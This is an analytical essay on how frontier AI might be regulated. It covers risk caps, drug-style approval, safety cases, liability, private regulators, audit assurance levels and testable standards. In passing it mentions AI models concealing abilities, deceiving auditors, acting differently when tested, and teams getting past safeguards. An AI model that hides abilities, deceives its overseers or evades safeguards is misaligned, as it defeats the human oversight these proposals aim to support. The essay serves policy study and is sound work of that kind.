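The most direct proposal is to cap the risk itself, as regulators do in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of UK nuclear plants, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those values, operators commonly have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers mostly limit what a model can do rather than capping the risk.

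Comparing a model with a cap requires estimating a probability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split the estimate into three parts and multiply them: the number of attacks people attempt in a year, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack would cause. They estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Where data are missing, experts supply a best guess and a range, and a computer draws many combinations from those ranges to show how the total varies.

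Suppose a regulator requires that there be at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that attackers will use a certain model to black out a region and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The numbers below are invented, and each best guess could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted in a year | 6.7 | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of breaking into the grid operator's network | 6.7% | 20% | 60% |
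| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of then causing a long blackout | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| **Expected disasters a year** | **0.000004** | **0.001** | **0.24** |

The best guess is

20 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the cap. But five threefold errors in the same direction multiply to 3⁵, or 243. The extremes therefore run from about 1 in 240,000 to a 22% chance of at least one disaster a year.

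The five guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined error is roughly 3^√5, or twelvefold, in either direction. The range is then about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 86, which still includes values on both sides of the cap. Assuming independence makes this range too narrow, because an expert who overrates attackers' skill will probably do so at every step.

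A developer could exploit this uncertainty. Lowering each of the five guesses by 37%, which is well within the ranges, would be enough to bring the estimate down to the cap. A regulator could make that harder by asking different outside experts to estimate each step, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. But the information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on how many people want to attack a power grid.

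The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts made estimates for one kind, and language models playing experts covered the rest. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time appeared to raise the expected damage. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the experts were less certain when they had to imagine more capable AI. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better data on one step would not have removed most of it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

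A rough estimate can still settle a question if it is far enough from the limit. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated the yearly damage if the public had free access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They started from $500 billion a year for cybercrime without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and arrived at about $68 billion in extra damage. Starting from $100 billion would still give about $14 billion, far above the $1 billion in California's law that they used for comparison. But many of their other inputs are their own guesses, and they left out the help that AI gives defenders. Most of the $68 billion also comes from ordinary crimes such as phishing, whereas California's figure refers to a single incident. The estimate is therefore a reason to restrict access to such a model, but it provides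 little evidence about the risk of catastrophes.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues declined to propose a number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply knowledge, and there are no agreed tests for the later, practical stages, which have the most serious consequences.

Someone would also have to choose the cap. Across industries and countries, the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to Koessler and colleagues. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public first decide on an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk use of AI, and that engineers then test systems against it. It finds that no major jurisdiction has taken the first step. China's pass marks for chatbots come close, but a standards committee chose them rather than the public.

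Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, and that a limit set in advance would at least stop them from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. Until the estimates improve, they recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds and as one of several considerations in release decisions. The estimates are too uncertain to support much more than this. In the blackout example, a regulator could not defend a ban in court, but it could see that it needs a better test of how likely the attackers are to reach the control systems.

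### Approval on the model of medicines

A medicine may go on sale only after its maker has tested it and a regulator has accepted the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation and ask whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system would suit frontier models. A drug company tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy volunteers for basic toxicity, and then on patients for safety and effectiveness. The regulator follows the trials, receives the data and decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, it can still order more trials or withdraw the drug.

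The regulator's veto over new drugs improves the testing. Companies usually have to collect more evidence than they would by choice. They also have a reason to be honest, because the same regulator will judge their next drug.

Approval can work without a numerical limit on risk, but it assumes that trials can reveal the important harms. In drug trials, for example, doctors know to look for liver damage and can measure it. If a drug damages the liver of 1 patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Testers of a frontier model cannot count biological attacks in the same way. They also have to think of a harm before they can test for it. Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

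Other assumptions behind drug approval also fit AI models badly. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, whereas customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. A drug that fails its trials can be stored safely, but someone can steal a rejected model, and its developer may keep using it internally. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so a release decision would have come too late to prevent them.

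Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The institutions that make approval work for medicines, such as standard trial methods and professional rules for doctors, developed alongside the regulator. Drug regulation is also less complete than it looks. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies. For AI, cloud companies could help detect large training runs, and a regulator could require approval before training as well as before release.

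Approval would be more workable if the agency answered a narrower question, such as whether the model has shown any of a list of dangerous abilities and, if so, whether its safeguards have passed a specified test. The Senate draft's power to block releases could work this way. The agency would then certify that the model met those conditions, without having to certify that it was safe.

### Safety cases and declared assumptions

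A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might claim that its model will not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It would support that claim with narrower ones, such as that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that filters block the rest, and support those with test results. Reviewers then look for the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's August risk report largely follows this form.

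A safety case that depends on many claims requires very high confidence in each one. If a case depends on five independent claims and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they can be only 77% confident that all five are true (0.95⁵). To reach 99% overall, they would need 99.8% confidence in every claim. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite this as a known difficulty in quantifying safety cases. Overlapping safeguards help because a case that still holds when any one of them fails requires less confidence in each.

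*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines the method from the viewpoint of safety engineers, who have used it for longer. They usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would rule out every release. To avoid this, the paper suggests the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. A developer would have to show that the burden of any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Reviewers could then check which precautions the developer had left out and why. They would still need a ceiling on risk like the one for UK nuclear plants, much as SB 1047 paired its duty of care with a ban on unreasonable risk.

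The AI Futures Project has proposed a version in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the group's worked example, in which this arrangement cuts the probability of a catastrophe during a rapid advance in AI from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are the group's judgements about a scenario, so they are not evidence that the arrangement would work. The arrangement would also need the same risk estimates as any other numerical cap.

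*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what a developer assumes when it argues that a model is safe because it failed a test. The developer assumes that it has thought of all the ways the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that its testers brought out the model's full ability. To predict whether the next model will be safe, it must also assume that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to notice them and stop. The paper proposes requiring developers to publish these assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and stop development if the tests reveal an unacceptable danger or the experts find the justification inadequate.

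They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is human misuse, because testers can study what human attackers know and do. They see no current way to justify several of these assumptions when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered.

By that reasoning, a strict version of the rule could halt frontier development now, whatever the tests found. People who think the danger is grave enough would consider this the right result, because they would put the burden of proof on the developer. Others would see it as a ban caused by the state of the science rather than by any fault in a model. No measurement can settle that disagreement, but the first half of the proposal doesn't depend on settling it. A regulator could require the list and the outside review, and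 reject any safety claim that the justified assumptions don't support. That would still be a process rule, but it would show which assumptions most need better science.

### Liability and insurance

With after-the-fact liability, the state does not have to predict harm, but victims have to prove that a model caused their loss. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose a model raises attackers' success rate from 10% to 16%. Out of every 16 successful attacks, 10 would have succeeded anyway and 6, or 37.5%, succeeded because of the model. Civil courts commonly require proof that a cause is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. If nothing distinguishes one attack from another, all 16 victims would lose their cases, and the developer would pay nothing for the 6 attacks its model made possible.

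A legislature could let courts award each victim 37.5% of the damages, so that the developer pays the right total. It could also require developers to keep records of use, so that investigators can tell which attackers had help from the model and what output they received. Records would not help with a model that people download and run on their own computers.

A harder problem is that the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, a twentieth of society's. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it no financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year on removing the risk.

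Compulsory insurance would make more money available and give insurers a reason to inspect their customers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists liability and mandatory insurance as ways to make the industry bear costs that now fall on the public. The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An insurer that accepted these estimates would need at least $2 billion a year in premiums to cover one $100 billion risk across the industry.

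Insurers have to predict a risk to price it, so insurance brings back the prediction problem that liability was supposed to avoid. But the prediction is at least made by a company that loses its own money if the estimate is too low. Insurers may prefer not to cover AI risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover from any frontier developer that sells to the state. Taxpayers or victims would still bear the cost of losses larger than the whole insurance market could pay.

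### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the outcomes and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every AI company in a given field would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write rules, inspect their customers and build monitoring technology. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcomes. The government could suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed.

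The proposal responds to governments' difficulty in hiring people who understand the technology. Its obvious weakness is that a private regulator might please its customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the poorly funded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. But they argue that the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that competitors would have a reason to expose cheating. They also accept that the market may fail where only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, which is close to the situation at the frontier. Hadfield was advising OpenAI at the time and Clark is a founder of Anthropic, both companies that such a system would regulate.

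The government also needs an outcome it can observe. In one of their examples, it tracks the accident rate of self-driving cars under each private regulator. Accidents are common enough to reveal a bad regulator, but catastrophes are too rare. If the models under one regulator cause a catastrophe once a century on average, there is a 90% chance that they cause none in ten years. If they cause catastrophes ten times as often, the chance is still 37%. The government would have to judge the regulators on their methods instead, as the licensing plan in the FRONTIER Act does. Regulatory markets therefore look promising for frequent harms such as fraud or discrimination, but much less so for catastrophes.

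### Outside auditing

All of these proposals depend on reliable information from inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues would obtain it by auditing the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

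| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
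| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and some access to the model's workings | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
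| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Cost is not much of an obstacle. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold at which the state laws treat a developer as large. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, which relied on the company's internal version of one document, fell well short of the second level.

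The level of assurance describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe a model is. An auditor with full access could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Even then, the auditor could not detect what no method can yet measure, such as whether a model has a hidden tendency that appears only in untested conditions. The Illinois audits will have an even narrower purpose, which is to check compliance with a process rule.

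Auditors may also be lenient with companies that pay them and could replace them next year. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, and at the third level they would forbid payment by the company under audit. They also propose an official body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Their most useful idea for lawmakers may be that an audit's conclusions should expire automatically when the model or its safeguards change materially.

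### What a regulator could require now

Some outcomes are narrow enough to test today. The law would have to state them as results of a specified test and imply nothing more.

For example, a law could require that a hired team of attackers fail to copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) within a set time and budget. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use a scale that ranks attackers from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of highly capable institutions (OC5). Commercial testers could probably imitate the lower and middle levels but could not credibly imitate the highest, so passing this test would not show that the weights were safe from a determined state.

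Resistance to misuse could be tested the same way. Three independent teams might each get 500 hours to find a repeatable way past the safeguards, and the model would pass if none succeeded. Using several teams reduces the role of luck. If each has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, all three will miss it only one time in eight. The teams would have to write new attacks for each model, since CAISI's hijacking test showed how misleading results from an old set can be.

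Reporting deadlines are process rules. They are easy to enforce, and lawmakers could immediately shorten them or extend them to near misses. A related outcome standard would limit how long a safeguard may stay broken. The regulator could arrange for harmless faults to be introduced into a developer's filters without warning the staff who monitor them, then time how long the staff take to notice. Anthropic overlooked the gap in its classifier for eleven months, far longer than a seven-day limit would have allowed.

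Anterola and colleagues suggest requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model completed the attack before 2026. In ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 then completed it twice and Mythos Preview six times. To guard against a lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero, but with the method they chose, a single success always meets that condition. Missing a capable model is the more serious risk. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, so a regulator should require at least 29 attempts, which would reduce that chance to 5%.

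| Matter | What the law would fix | Who would measure it | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Attackers of a stated skill fail within a stated time | Accredited security testers | Yes, except for the strongest attackers |
| Misuse of the model | Several teams find no repeatable way past the safeguards | Red-teamers the developer does not choose | Yes, for the stated effort |
| Broken safeguards | The longest time a fault may last | The regulator, using planted faults | Yes |
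| Hacking ability | Extra safeguards once a model completes a stated attack | A government institute | Yes, while the test remains hard enough |
| Help with biological weapons | The largest permitted increase in an attacker's chance of success | Unsettled; the practical stages lack agreed tests | No |
| Hidden harmful tendencies | A maximum rate in real use | Unsettled; test awareness can distort the results | No |
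| Catastrophe from any cause | A maximum yearly probability | Unsettled; the estimates are too uncertain | No |

Anterola and colleagues describe their hacking trigger as partly verifiable now but not yet enforceable, because no authority has the power to impose a shared minimum and audit what companies claim about access and safeguards. California, for instance, can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for failing to meet a limit that applies to all of them. Legal authority is therefore the main thing missing for the first four rows of the table.

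### Raising the standard without a new law

A legislature can act before evaluation science can support every limit. It could pass one statute that states the goals in general terms, sets the limits regulators can already enforce, and gives an agency the power to add others when the tests are good enough.

The statute would need to define "good enough", or the agency could delay forever or act too soon. Anterola and colleagues take three conditions from earlier work by Murray and colleagues. The leading models must not already score near the maximum, independent groups must have reproduced the results, and the test must bear directly on the risk. A legislature could add that different evaluators should reach the same verdict on the same model. Each new test would then pass through several stages:

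1. The agency publishes a test, and developers have to run it and report the results, with no pass mark.
2. Independent evaluators repeat it on the same models, and the agency publishes how far their results differ.
3. If the test meets the statutory conditions, the agency proposes a limit and consults the public on how much risk to accept.
4. The limit takes effect after a notice period. It lapses if the test stops meeting the conditions, and the agency has to replace it.

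In the first two stages, the test is only part of a process rule. In the fourth, it becomes an outcome standard without another vote in the legislature. Parts of this system already exist. European standards bodies could write a harmonised standard to replace the Code of Practice, and New York's new office can already require more detailed reports. Neither clearly has the power to set a maximum risk, so a legislature would have to grant it expressly.

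Critics could fairly object that agency officials would be deciding how much danger the public must accept. The legislature could keep that decision by writing the tolerable level of harm into the statute and letting the agency decide only which test scores correspond to it. In the US, this would also make it harder for a company to argue in court that the legislature had given the agency too little guidance.

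Companies may also lobby the agency to leave every test at the reporting stage. To make that harder, the statute could require the agency to decide every year whether to set a limit for each test, and to publish each decision with its reasons. It could also let outsiders challenge a refusal in court. The agency would then have to explain whether it refused because it lacked a reliable measurement or for some other reason.
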